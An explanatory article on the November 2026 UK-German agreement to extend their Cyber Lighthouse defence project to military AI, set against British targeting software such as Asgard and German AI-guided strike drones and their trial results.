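# The UK-German agreement of November 2026 to develop military AI together

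## What is military AI, and how were Britain and Germany already cooperating on defence?

On 2 November 2026 the British and German defence ministers, Wes Streeting and Boris Pistorius, announced in Berlin that their countries would together research, test and introduce artificial intelligence for their armed forces. They are widening the Cyber Lighthouse, a joint project on cyber security and information sharing begun in 2025, to do this, according to China Military Online's *Germany, UK accelerate defense cooperation in emerging domains* (2026).

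### Uses of military AI

Military AI is software that learns from data or reasons over it, and that armed forces use for analysis, planning, cyber operations, or steering vehicles and weapons. The term covers both a program that sorts aerial photographs and one that guides a drone into a tank.

One major use of military AI is analysing sensor data, because armed forces record far more than people can look at or listen to. A patrol aircraft hunting a submarine drops floating microphones into the sea, and each sends back hours of sound, nearly all of it from waves, animals and merchant ships. Software trained on earlier recordings can flag the few minutes that resemble a submarine's machinery, so an operator only has to listen to those.

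Other software helps people make decisions. Suppose a command post sees twelve drones and missiles approaching and has eight interceptors left. A program can estimate where each one will land and propose which to target first. Staff officers could do the same calculation, but probably not in time to act on it.

In vehicles and weapons, AI takes over part of the steering. A small drone usually depends on a radio link to its pilot and on satellite navigation, and an enemy can jam both. Software that compares the view from the drone's camera with a stored map lets it find its way without either. Related software can keep a moving vehicle centred in the camera's view and guide the drone into it.

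The fourth use is in computer networks. A defender can run software that learns what normal traffic on a military network looks like and raises an alarm when, say, a clerk's account starts copying thousands of files at three in the morning. An attacker can use AI to search an opponent's programs for flaws that would let them break in, and a defender can run the same search to find and repair those flaws.

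Decision support and weapon steering can overlap, but they differ in what a person still decides. A decision-support system sorts information and proposes options or targets, leaving the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

An officer might use software in either of two ways to attack tanks in a column of vehicles on a road. In the first, the software marks three vehicles on a screen as probable tanks. The officer checks the picture, looks for civilians nearby, and orders fire on one of the vehicles or on none. In the second, the officer launches a strike drone, an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself on its target, and sets it to attack any tank it finds in the area. The officer still decides to attack, where, for how long, and against what kind of object, but the software, rather than a person, picks the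 particular vehicle. It does this perhaps twenty minutes after launch, when the column may have moved on and something else may be on the road.

An autonomous weapon and a decision-support system can use the same recognition software, so neither the software nor the aircraft determines which kind of system it is. A strike drone may or may not be an autonomous weapon. If the pilot picks out the tank on the screen and the software only holds the course for the last few hundred metres, a person has selected the target, and the drone is not an autonomous weapon in this sense. The distinction doesn't depend on how well the person decides. An officer with five seconds to approve each of fifty proposals is still using a decision-support system, though the officer may be exercising little judgement.

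### The Trinity House Agreement

The framework for the Berlin announcement is the Trinity House Agreement, which Pistorius and John Healey, then the British Defence Secretary, signed at Trinity House in London on 23 October 2024.

In a joint communiqué, the German Federal Ministry of Defence's *UK-Germany Trinity House Agreement on Defence*, the two ministries gave Russia's war against Ukraine as their first reason for the agreement. They wanted to deter further attacks by building up their forces and arms industries, and to strengthen the European contribution to NATO, to which both countries belong. Both already had bilateral agreements with France, so the new one also filled the gap between Britain and Germany and was meant to lay the ground for closer work among all three.

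The Polish Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, wrote in *Britain and Germany Sign Trinity House Agreement on Defence Cooperation* that the German government's economic aim was long-term access to the British arms market for German companies. German firms have since been bringing factories to Britain. A year after the signing, the British government put their promised investment in its defence industry at £800 million over a decade.

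The text itself, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Agreement on Defence co-operation* (2024), is short and mostly about who meets whom. At the top stands the Defence Ministerial Council, in which the two ministers, with their most senior officers when necessary, set priorities and settle disputes. It decides by consensus, so either side can block a proposal. Three bodies report to it:

- The Military Steering Committee oversees cooperation between the armed forces. Its main task is interoperability, the ability of two forces' systems to exchange data and act on it together, and it also works on military doctrine.
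- The Ministerial Group on Equipment and Capability Co-operation handles joint equipment and industrial projects.
- The Defence Policy Dialogue is for exchanges on policy and on threats further off, with a sub-group on nuclear issues.

One of the Council's tasks is to identify new areas for cooperation, which is how AI entered the partnership. The ministers announced their plan at a Council meeting, according to *Germany and UK expand defence cooperation* (deutschland.de, 2026). A joint AI system would probably concern both the Military Steering Committee and the equipment group, since it has to be built and both forces have to be able to use it.

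Under Section 10, the agreement "is not considered a treaty under international law" and creates no binding rights or obligations. Either ministry can leave on ninety days' written notice. The two sides are to resolve disputes by negotiating through diplomatic channels, without a court or arbitrator. They are to share costs and benefits "equitably", but the text contains no sums. They may conclude separate written agreements or arrangements for anything more specific. Purchases follow each country's own contract rules.

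PISM found the Trinity House Agreement narrower than the Lancaster House Treaty between Britain and France, and noted that ministers rather than heads of government had signed it. A project under the agreement therefore begins as a political promise and becomes a firm commitment only when the two sides fund it and sign contracts.

### The four original lighthouse projects

To give the agreement some substance, the ministries attached what they called lighthouse projects, flagship undertakings on which the two forces would work especially closely. The communiqué sets out four:

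- Under Deep Precision Strike and Defence, the two countries are to develop a non-nuclear weapon with a much longer range than today's, and to coordinate their defences against aircraft and missiles.
- Under Uncrewed Aerial Systems and Future Connectivity, they are to fit common missiles to their drones and explore a "combat cloud", a network through which different aircraft share data.
- The Land Strategic Partnership is about NATO's eastern flank, where the armies are to coordinate exercises, develop doctrine and uncrewed systems, and cooperate on vehicles such as the Boxer armoured carrier.
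- Undersea Co-operation in the Northern Seas joins the two countries' ships, submarines and patrol aircraft in tracking underwater activity in the North Atlantic and North Sea, partly to protect infrastructure on the seabed.

Later accounts list the joint projects differently. In *Aviation co-operation at core of Germany-UK defence pact*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Jennings counted ten joint enterprises, nearly half of them in combat aviation. China Military Online gives the number as four but names only precision strike and defence, unmanned systems and future communications. It leaves out the land and undersea projects and counts the single project on drones and connectivity as two. The governments have kept to four, the number of headings in the communiqué. Each heading has a longer list of tasks under it, so counting the tasks gives a higher number.

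AI was a small part of the plans from the start. The communiqué mentions it twice, both times among the medium-term aims. The armies are to write doctrine for future land warfare "supported by Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Disruptive Technologies", and the same phrase follows the plan to explore new ways of watching the seabed. The undersea plan is close to the submarine example above, with a lot of sound but few events of interest. The communiqué does not explain what AI would do for doctrine, and its wording could cover almost anything.

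In its closing paragraph, which turned out to matter more, the ministries described cyber, communications and information systems as the "backbone and connective tissue" of the whole programme. In October 2024 they had no lighthouse project for these systems.

### From the first Council to the Kensington Treaty

The Defence Ministerial Council held its first meeting in Berlin on 15 May 2025. The main news, announced in the UK government's *New 2,000 km "deep precision strike" weapon*, was that the planned strike weapon would have a range of over 2,000 kilometres. The two governments had not confirmed the range before that day.

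The rest was smaller and more practical. The German Federal Ministry of Defence's *Joint Statement on Trinity House Progress* lists what the two sides had done in just under seven months:

- German crews had flown twice on British P-8A Poseidons, the patrol aircraft that Germany was about to receive as well.
- The ministers signed an agreement towards buying new Sting Ray torpedoes together for those aircraft.
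- The armies had signed a common vision statement, and Germany could now buy military bridges through an existing British contract.
- The air forces had written a "Flight Plan" for connecting their systems.

This is a fair record for such a short time, but much of it is purchases and visits, which are easier than joint development. The strike weapon is the harder test, and two months later the governments were aiming to deliver it "within a decade".

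The ministers also said in May they were intensifying their work on "digitalisation and cyber", but did not name a project. They planned a forum for the two countries' defence trade associations, and the forum first met in June.

On 17 July 2025 the two countries signed a much broader document in London, the Treaty on Friendship and Bilateral Cooperation, or Kensington Treaty. It covers defence, foreign policy, migration, trade, research and school trips. Unlike the Trinity House Agreement, it is a treaty between states. Its most important promise, in Article 3, is that each country "shall assist" the other, including by military means, if it is attacked. The two countries already had a duty of mutual defence as NATO members, which the treaty reaffirms.

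The language on defence cooperation itself is softer. In the full text published by the UK government, *Treaty between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, the preamble commends the Trinity House Agreement, and Article 7 takes up that agreement's aims of interoperability and joint industrial work, largely in phrases such as "shall seek to enhance". The treaty mentions AI elsewhere, in two articles. Article 4 lists the malign use of AI by hostile states among the threats the two countries will face together, and Article 15, on science and technology, refers to AI's "secure and responsible advancement". Neither article mentions AI for the two countries' own forces.

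The treaty came with an implementation plan of 17 priority projects, which a joint cabinet of the two governments is to review every two years. The UK government's *Friendship and Bilateral Cooperation Treaty* lists the Trinity House Agreement as the second project, with the same four strands as in 2024.

Ratification of the treaty took more than a year. The British government laid it before the House of Commons on 7 January 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Treaty, done at London on 17 July 2025* (2026). The Bundestag, the German parliament, had approved it by early March, when Table.Media's *Friendship treaty with the UK* (2026) warned that domestic politics in Britain could endanger its implementation. Andy Burnham later replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister. He and the German Chancellor, Friedrich Merz, still completed ratification by exchanging the documents in Berlin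 on 8 October 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Joint UK-Germany Statement* (2026).

At the same meeting they agreed on a partnership against sabotage, cyber attacks and other hybrid threats, and on an "Industrial Tech Corridor" to connect young AI companies with industrial customers. The announcement on military AI followed less than four weeks later.

### The Cyber Lighthouse of 2025

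On 23 October 2025, the first anniversary of the Trinity House Agreement, Healey and Pistorius announced a fifth lighthouse project at RAF Lossiemouth, the Scottish air base from which Britain's Poseidons fly. It covers cyber and information systems, which had lacked a project until then. The official announcement is the UK government's *UK and Germany to jointly hunt Russian submarines from Lossiemouth*. Table.Media's *Pistorius and Healey deepen Trinity House Agreement* (2025), published the next day, confirms the date and reports that Pistorius signed an agreement on reconnaissance and cyber cooperation.

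The project has three aims. The first is to align the two countries' cyber forces, Britain's then-new Cyber and Specialist Operations Command and Germany's Cyber and Information Domain Service. The second is to build a secure cloud network through which the two countries can share information in real time while defending against cyber attacks. The third is to share data, intelligence and operational tools with each other and with other NATO allies. The ministers also promised to work more closely together to protect NATO's transport and logistics networks from cyber threats.

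The British government described all this as cyber security and "defensive activity", but the announcement does not define "operational tools", which is a broad term. It also gives no budget for the cloud network and no date for it to be working.

The cloud is the part that matters most for AI, because software that learns needs a great deal of data in one place and in a common format. Two armed forces normally keep their data on separate systems, under separate security rules. If British and German crews both record submarines in the North Atlantic, a program can learn from both sets of recordings only after someone combines them. A network that both forces trust with secret material would make that possible, which may be why the ministers later chose this project for their work on AI. But a year after the launch, China Military Online still described real-time links over such a cloud as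 something to expect in the future, in an article by two writers who work at a Chinese military university.

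## What did the two governments agree on 2 November 2026?

Streeting and Pistorius agreed to extend the Cyber Lighthouse to AI and to cooperate more closely on developing, testing and applying it. They did not name any system or budget. On the same day, officials signed an arrangement on torpedoes and the ministers reported progress on an existing missile programme, so AI was among the least advanced items on the agenda.

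### How the day went

Streeting made the plan public in an article for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a leading German daily, before the two ministers met. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua published a summary, *英德两国拟将人工智能纳入军事合作* (高, 2026), based on a report by the German agency dpa. According to the summary, Britain and Germany would jointly test and develop AI and gradually bring it into their armed forces. Streeting wrote that this would deepen the defence relationship, and presented AI as the next field after the cyber cooperation of 2025. Representatives of both governments and of companies were to hold talks in early 2027 to move the plan forward.

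German wire reports differed slightly on whose plan it was. *Deutschland und Großbritannien bauen KI-Forschung beim Militär aus* (2026) attributed the idea of joint AI research and development to Streeting's article. dpa-AFX's *London und Berlin wollen Militär-Zusammenarbeit auf KI ausweiten* (2026) said in its opening that both ministers wanted it. Pistorius almost certainly knew of the plan beforehand, since the two ministers included it in their joint statement the same day.

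The first headlines were based on Streeting's newspaper article, not the joint statement. Euronews published its report at 14:23 Berlin time and Xinhua's summary followed about a minute later, with the ministers' meeting still described as due that afternoon. The only date attached to the AI plan, for talks with industry, also comes from Streeting's article. Reports on the article mention the talks, but Xinhua's later report on the joint statement does not.

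At the press conference, Pistorius said relations between the two countries were better than ever and that they were turning plans into action. Xinhua's *Germany, Britain pledge to enhance defence ties* (2026) lists as examples the long-range strike weapon and joint purchases of missiles, artillery and bridging equipment. Streeting spoke of a threat unprecedented since the Cold War and called for the two defence industries to work more closely together. The report mentions AI only in connection with Streeting's article.

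Other coverage in Germany also put equipment first. The defence news site hartpunkt ran the headline *Pistorius kündigt weitere gemeinsame Rüstungsprojekte mit Großbritannien an* (2026), or "Pistorius announces further joint armament projects with Britain". The summary on deutschland.de, a German portal for readers abroad, opens with precision weapons, Eurofighter missiles and space, and mentions AI in half a sentence further down. Short news reports leave out much of what ministers say, but AI seems to have been given more prominence in Britain than in Germany.

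### The AI passage, clause by clause

The ministers issued a joint statement after the talks. The fullest account of it is *德英将深化人工智能等领域防务合作* by 张 and 李 (2026), two Xinhua correspondents in Berlin. They cover AI in one sentence, reporting that the two sides decided to extend the Cyber Lighthouse to AI and to strengthen cooperation on the research and development, testing and application of related technologies (translated from Chinese).

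That is a Chinese paraphrase, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on a single verb. China Military Online lists the same three activities in English, although it may be based on the Xinhua report. Streeting's article also supports the list, since Xinhua's English report on it describes the two countries testing, developing and deploying AI.

**Extending the Cyber Lighthouse.** The ministers "decided" to extend the Cyber Lighthouse to include AI, but the work to be done under the extension remains open. In the same report, they are only "exploring" areas of cooperation in space. Because they added AI to an existing project instead of creating a separate one, AI work can start with the two cyber commands that the project already links and the secure cloud they are planning.

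The scope of the extension is less clear. On a narrow reading, AI would serve the project's existing purposes. For example, the two commands might build a program that watches both countries' networks for intruders, or one that sorts the intelligence they share. On a broad reading, the Cyber Lighthouse would cover military AI of every kind, including software for hunting submarines or steering drones.

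Streeting's article supports the broad reading, since it was about AI in the armed forces generally. China Military Online takes a similar view, writing that cooperation is growing from a cyber security platform into "digital military infrastructure". But the joint statement deals with drones separately, under air force cooperation, which suggests that the AI item was not meant to cover them fully. The two governments will probably start with software for data and networks, under wording loose enough for the ministers to add more later.

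**Research and development.** For the program that watches for intruders, research could mean that British and German scientists compare methods for spotting an unusual login. Development would mean building a working program to an agreed requirement, and somebody would have to write that requirement, pay for the work and own the result. The ministers promised to strengthen cooperation, which does not require a product. They could keep that promise with either a regular exchange of research findings or a jointly owned program.

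**Testing.** The two countries could do no more than show each other how their own programs had performed, or they could go as far as running one program on both networks, against the same simulated attacks, and agreeing in advance how many it must catch. The reported passage leaves open whether the German forces would accept a British test result or repeat the test themselves. China Military Online also expresses doubt, saying it "remains to be seen" whether the two countries can establish common testing standards.

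**Application.** This term goes furthest because it covers soldiers' use of the software, but it does not commit the two countries to using the same software or to starting at the same time. Britain could put a jointly tested program into service while Germany waited for another year of trials, and both would be within the wording. According to the dpa report relayed by 高, the forces will introduce AI "gradually", which leaves the pace to them.

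The AI passage, as Xinhua reports it, does not mention weapons, although other parts of the same statement cover a missile, a torpedo and drones. Joint work on software that recognises tanks would fit the wording, as would a programme confined to cyber defence and supply planning. The reported passage also does not require people to approve attacks, so any such limit would have to come from the law or from each country's own policy.

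### What the ministers left open

- **Systems:** On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *UK and Germany to jointly develop military AI in 2027* (2026) noted that nobody had named specific systems.
- **Budget:** Euronews found no figures either. The two governments can attach money to a technology when they are ready to. In their statement of 8 October, published by the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham and Merz raised joint funding for quantum technology research to €19.5 million and the number of projects from five to ten.
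- **Lead bodies:** The two cyber commands are the obvious candidates, because the Cyber Lighthouse is theirs. But neither Xinhua's report on the joint statement nor the summary on deutschland.de says who is in charge of the AI work, or whether the Trinity House group for joint equipment will have a part in it.
- **Companies:** Streeting announced talks with company representatives, but the reports on the article name no firms and do not say how the governments will choose whom to invite. A large arms manufacturer and a young software company would probably want quite different projects.
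- **Deadlines:** The governments have given a rough time for the first talks. They have not given one for a first trial or for bringing a system into service.

### What is due in 2027

The Euronews headline can easily mislead because the year in the page's title and web address suggests that joint development will take place in 2027. The summary underneath says only that government and industry will meet "next spring" to shape the plan. The German edition, *UK und Deutschland planen gemeinsame Militär-KI ab 2027* (2026), is a little more cautious in saying "from 2027", but it still implies a start date that the ministers had not announced. The web address of the Hungarian edition is the most accurate, since it refers to the two countries holding talks on military AI in 2027.

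Reports also differ on the season. Euronews gives "next spring", and the dpa report, as Xinhua relayed it, gives "early 2027". A meeting in March would fit both. The German edition of Euronews uses *Frühjahr*, which Germans apply loosely to the months from about February to May, and this may explain the difference. Until the governments publish a date, the timing can't be narrowed beyond the first few months of 2027.

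Two other meetings are easy to confuse with these talks. The British and German governments plan joint consultations in early 2027, where they want to sign a memorandum of understanding on space. They have not said whether the talks on military AI will take place on the same occasion. Burnham and Merz also announced a round table for the Industrial Tech Corridor later in autumn 2026, with the heads of large contractors, growing AI companies and senior officials. Some firms may attend both the round table and the military AI talks, but the corridor is for industrial uses of AI, and the October statement does not mention military ones.

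### How AI compares with the other results

On 2 November the ministers dealt with several projects. Some already had a signed agreement or a development programme, while others were still plans.

| Project | What happened on 2 November | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sting Ray torpedoes | Armaments officials signed an arrangement on buying them | Signed arrangement |
| Strike weapon with a range above 2,000 km | The ministers reported marked progress | Running programme |
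| Eurofighter missiles | The ministers announced plans to buy them jointly | Intention |
| Space | The ministers agreed on a new joint project | Intention, with a memorandum due in early 2027 |
| Drones and air combat | The ministers promised closer work between the air forces | Intention |
| Military AI | The ministers extended the Cyber Lighthouse to AI | Intention, with industry talks due in early 2027 |

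The Sting Ray is a British lightweight torpedo for the two countries' Poseidon aircraft. The signing of an agreement to buy it on 2 November, which 张 and 李 report from the joint statement, was the most concrete result of the day. The ministers had already signed an agreement towards the purchase in May 2025, and the German government (2025) listed a signed agreement on joint procurement that July, when the new version of the torpedo was still under development. The November document is presumably more detailed. It came nearly eighteen months after the first, even though the torpedo was a known type of weapon and both countries had already chosen the aircraft. The AI plan has no agreed product yet, so it could well take longer to reach the same point.

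The strike weapon programme is more clearly defined than the AI plan. In March 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *UK and Germany advance deep precision strike missile programme*, the plan was to develop a ground-launched version first, study versions for aircraft and ships, and have the weapons in service in the 2030s. In October, Luke Pollard received the German state secretary for armament and innovation for talks at Lancaster House in London (Langford, 2026, *Britain and Germany review joint strike programme*). At the November press conference, Pistorius said that discussions with industry were moving ahead and that other European countries could join. The programme is still years from delivering a weapon, but it has a required range, a first version and a rough date, while the AI plan has no equivalent of these.

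The joint purchase of missiles for the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that both air forces fly, is at an earlier stage. *Germany and UK expand defence cooperation* lists it among the plans for air defence, without giving a number or mentioning a contract. It is still more specific than the AI plan, because the two sides know what kind of product they want to buy and which aircraft it has to fit. Britain also signalled that it was open to German participation in GCAP, the fighter aircraft it is developing with Italy and Japan, though all three partners would have to agree.

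Space is the closest comparison with AI, since both were new to the partnership's list of projects and neither has a published budget. The ministers gave space its own project, covering surveillance of objects in orbit and observation of the earth, and the joint statement adds satellite communications as a possible field. In their October statement, Burnham and Merz had already anticipated the memorandum and promised immediate work on rocket launches, including from SaxaVord, a spaceport in Scotland. The space plan will therefore have a document to sign at a set occasion, while the next step for AI is to discuss what the plan should contain.

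### Since the announcement

Ten days after the Berlin meeting, Britain agreed on an AI partnership with Norway. The Cabinet Office published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 12 November. Like the agreement with Germany, it is a statement of intent, but it is broader, covering computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. Britain therefore wants to work on AI for defence with at least two European countries, and a system or standard developed with one might later be useful to the other.

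In an assessment published by China Military Online on 27 November, Jia Zhenzhen and Zheng Siqing called the decision an upgrade of existing cooperation and a clear signal that its focus was shifting towards new technologies. They also wrote that the arrangements "remain at the stage of directional consensus", meaning that the two sides agree on their aims but have not settled how to achieve them. Jia and Zheng work for a military that has its own reasons to watch European rearmament, so their view of British and German motives deserves some caution. However, their description of how far the arrangements have progressed matches the open points above.

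The equipment side of the partnership also progressed. Höller (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Fifth Poseidon submarine hunter lands in Germany, completing Berlin's first batch*, that Germany had received five of the eight Poseidons it has ordered.

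## What military AI do the two countries already have?

Britain has put most of its effort into software that connects sensors, commanders and weapons. Germany has ordered AI-guided strike drones and is testing a surveillance network for its brigade in Lithuania. In early December 2026 all these programmes were still in trials or development. They already overlap, since both armies have tried the same drones and the German company Helsing works for both.

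### Britain's digital targeting web

The Strategic Defence Review, the British government's June 2025 plan for the armed forces, called for a "digital targeting web" across the army, navy and air force. Units have long passed targets to one another, but often by radio or by copying coordinates between systems, which causes delays. The government wants a sensor in one service to supply a target to a weapon in another without those delays.

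POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes the web in terms of sensors, deciders and effectors. An effector is whatever acts on the target, such as a tank, an armed drone or artillery. For example, an air force drone might film a missile launcher beside a wood, and an army radar might pick up something at the same spot. Software would work out that the two reports probably concern one object, suggest what it is, and list the weapons within range. A commander would then decide whether to attack and with which weapon, and the order would go straight to its crew.

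According to POST, Britain's forces will build the web from existing and new equipment, and each service contributes its own projects, such as the Royal Navy's Maritime Fighting Web. Much of the work is therefore getting older systems to exchange data.

In 2025 the British government planned to have its Digital Targeting Web running by 2027 at a cost of £1 billion (Army Technology, 2025). Its Defence Investment Plan of 30 June 2026 allocated another £1.8 billion, according to Rozouvan's *UK DIP 2026*. In *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, the defence think tank RUSI doubts that the money will produce results on time, citing complicated organisation, procurement and funding, and a lack of measures of success. Without measures such as the number of minutes between a sighting and a strike and how often the target was correctly identified, the ministry could declare the web finished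 in 2027 with very little of it working.

The underlying networks are also weak. In December 2025 Brigadier Jamie Balfour, the ministry's head of digital strategy, called the forces' data and the network that processes it "exceptionally vulnerable", according to Rozouvan in *UK MoD overhauling digital strategy amid concerns over 'exceptionally vulnerable' networks*.

### Asgard, the British Army's part of the web

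Asgard is the part of the web that has progressed furthest. UK Defence Journal reports that the Defence Secretary announced it in October 2024, the ministry issued contracts in January 2025, and the army had a prototype in the field four months later at Hedgehog, a NATO exercise in Estonia. That is very fast for a defence project, and the army managed it partly by combining products that companies already had.

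The information comes from drones, other sensors and soldiers. Soldiers on foot carry their own part of the system, the Dismounted Data System. DE&S, the ministry's procurement agency, supported its development, and the army then tested it in Estonia. The Danish company Systematic supplies the command software, which shows everyone the same picture of the battlefield. Systematic worked on the software with Helsing, which makes AI for finding targets, and the mapping company Esri, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Systematic supports British Army's project ASGARD with digital command centre*. The AI sorts the reports and helps soldiers decide what to attack, and a precision weapon then strikes the target.

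The British Army says Asgard will make it ten times more lethal over ten years, and that decisions which used to take hours now take minutes. The tenfold increase is a target, so it isn't evidence of how well the software works. The claim about faster decisions was made after a successful exercise and doesn't cover accuracy, so it could be true even if staff mistook burnt-out trucks for tanks.

The army planned the next test for the second quarter of 2026, at the level of a corps, which commands several divisions. In May 2026 hundreds of soldiers used the targeting web with Asgard in the exercise Arrcade Strike, as Rozouvan notes in the article on the investment plan. Minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that upgrades would follow in steps between 2026 and 2029, UK Defence Journal reported. Asgard is therefore more than a demonstration model, but it is not finished.

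More companies joined the programme in January 2026, when the ministry named 26 firms for a four-year contract to develop "advanced digital decision-supporting capabilities". Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* calls the same products "autonomous targeting systems" and quotes critics who expect faster targeting to kill more civilians. The ministry's term is more accurate as long as a person approves each attack.

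### Britain's access to Ukrainian battlefield data

On 24 August 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a declaration in Kyiv that gives Britain access to Ukraine's large collection of wartime pictures of tanks. Software that recognises tanks needs many pictures of them, preferably muddy, half hidden and seen through smoke, which armed forces at peace have few of.

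The data are in a platform called Avengers AI Labs. Thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors along the front supply it with images of millions of objects, including tanks, artillery, infantry and Russian Shahed attack drones, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026). A company would train a model on some of these images, then test it on images left out of the training. Britain is to be the first foreign partner with access. The platform does not carry out attacks, and whether a person approves a strike depends on the system that uses the trained model.

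Pilot projects involve three British startups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. The most advanced project turns buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor for guarding military bases. Footsteps and vehicles slightly disturb the light in the cable, and AI trained partly on Ukrainian data has to distinguish an intruder from harmless activity such as a passing lorry. In August the government said this system was about to go into use at a British defence site, to detect protesters as well as hostile agents. In another project, the two countries will explore low-power AI chips for drones and robots. These projects are modest for what the government called a "landmark" deal, but base security is a sensible place to start because a guard can easily check a false alarm.

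The declaration is loosely worded and creates no legal obligations. The full text, the Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026), sets out plans for cooperation between the two sides' governments, companies and universities. They will start with pilots and add further arrangements "within the next few months". The Next Web's *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities*, written before the full text was released, criticised the lack of a budget, timetable or list of milestones. The full text includes none of these.

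One clause lets Britain and Ukraine extend the results of their work to "trusted allies and partners" by mutual agreement, so Britain needs Ukraine's consent to share them with Germany. The clause covers "outputs", which would more naturally mean a trained model than the images used to train it.

In September 2026 Britain also began work with the United States on an AI and autonomy partnership between the British ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), which announced the partnership, also reported that Excalibur, a 12-metre uncrewed submarine built in Plymouth, had fired a heavyweight torpedo in British waters. Neither country had done that from an uncrewed submarine before. The firing showed that such a vessel can launch a weapon,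 but not that software can find the right target for it.

### Germany's strike drones

Germany decided only in 2025 to buy strike drones. Janes reported that it began that April with two contracts for a large number of drones for soldiers to test, and that the results would determine whether it bought more. In February 2026 the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, signed contracts for two models, the HX-2 from Helsing and the Virtus from the Berlin startup Stark.

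Each contract has an initial value of about €269 million, according to DroneXL (2026). Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gives the planned numbers as 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus drones. That works out to roughly €63,000 per HX-2 and €122,000 per Virtus, though the contracts may also cover launchers, software and training. The ministry had hoped for options worth up to €4.3 billion in total, but parliament capped spending at €1 billion per manufacturer.

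The HX-2 takes off from a catapult and has four forward-facing motors. Helsing states a range of up to 100 kilometres. The Virtus takes off vertically. It can stay in the air for up to 75 minutes and fly up to 130 kilometres, according to ntv's *Bundeswehr erhält bald Virtus-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026). Neither range figure shows whether the drone would still have a radio link or a clear picture at that distance.

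A strike drone is only the last part of a larger system, which the Bundeswehr calls a reconnaissance and strike network. The Bundeswehr Planning Office describes how it works in a text published as SPARTANAT's *Test of an AI-powered drone network* (2026):

1. Reconnaissance drones search an area, while strike drones circle nearby.
2. Command software, developed by the Bundeswehr itself, combines the drones of different makers into one system and sends a target to a strike drone.
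3. The operator sees the target on a screen and decides whether to attack it.
4. After that decision the drone can carry on by itself, so enemy jamming of the radio link doesn't stop it.

A Ukrainian crew described much the same sequence to a reporter in DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The crew usually flies the HX-2 towards a target that a reconnaissance pilot has found. The drone can also identify targets by itself, but the pilot has to confirm one before the drone flies on autonomously. The crew's commander said the software can't detect whether a target has already been destroyed. A tired or hurried operator could waste a drone on a wreck.

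Used in this way, neither model is an autonomous weapon, because a person chooses the target. But Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)* reports that, according to Stark, the Virtus can seek its own targets when jammed and fly home if it finds none. It would be an autonomous weapon if that function were switched on and no confirmation were required. The Bundeswehr's press office says that its operators decide, according to CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026).

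### What the drone trials found

The results vary a great deal with the date and the conditions:

| When and where | Conditions | HX-2 | Virtus |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Kenya | British Army exercise, no warheads | 5 hits | 0 hits in 2 attacks |
| October 2025, Munster | German army trial, no live warheads | 17 hits in 17 attacks | 0 hits in 2 attacks |
| 2025, Ukraine | Trials at the front | 5 hits in 14 cases | – |
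| By December 2025, Germany | Army trials | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| August and November 2026, mainly Meppen | Live warheads, hard targets | Passed in November | Passed in August |
| November 2026, Lithuania | Inert warheads, tank targets | Hit | Hit |

The *Financial Times* first reported Stark's failures at the end of October 2025, and Harici's *'A disaster for Stark'* (2025) retells the story in detail. In Kenya, at the exercise Haraka Storm, the companies flew drones without warheads into targets to simulate an attack. Stark told the soldiers it was willing to lose only two of its four drones, and did not let them operate the drones. Both of its attacks failed. Someone familiar with the German trial, at Munster in the north of the country, called it "a disaster for Stark". Two more attacks failed there in front of soldiers and industry representatives, and one drone went out of control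 and crashed in a wood.

Stark's misses are well supported. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark* drew on more than a dozen people with knowledge of the Kenyan exercise, and reported that Stark brought four drones and launched two, both of which missed "considerably". The details are less certain. Harici says a battery caught fire when a drone hit the ground, while one of Resilience Media's sources said it burned in the air. The Jerusalem Post swaps Helsing's results, giving 17 hits in Kenya and five in Germany, whereas Harici and Jalopnik both give five in Kenya and 17 in Germany. Kohanets and Frolova also report the German result, 17 hits from 17 launches at Munster, in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*.

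Stark did not deny the misses, but said it had crashed "not once or twice, but hundreds of times" and that this was how it developed its drones. In Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, a spokesperson called both exercises experimental and said that Stark had successfully flown more than a dozen missions in Kenya. That claim and the two misses can both be true, because a drone can complete a flight without attacking anything. The company also said that it was still adapting the British and German versions, and that in Ukraine a separate reconnaissance drone finds the target for the Virtus. A source at the British defence ministry defended Stark, telling Resilience Media that a company without failures was probably not pushing hard enough.

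The Kenyan results do not compare the two drones on equal terms. Equipment from ARX Robotics, another German startup, guided Helsing's drones to their targets. The crews may have differed too. Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya* reports that soldiers from a Scottish battalion operated the HX-2 for 18 days at Haraka Storm without direct support from the developer. But that information came from a Helsing employee who had worked alongside the soldiers, so it is not an independent assessment.

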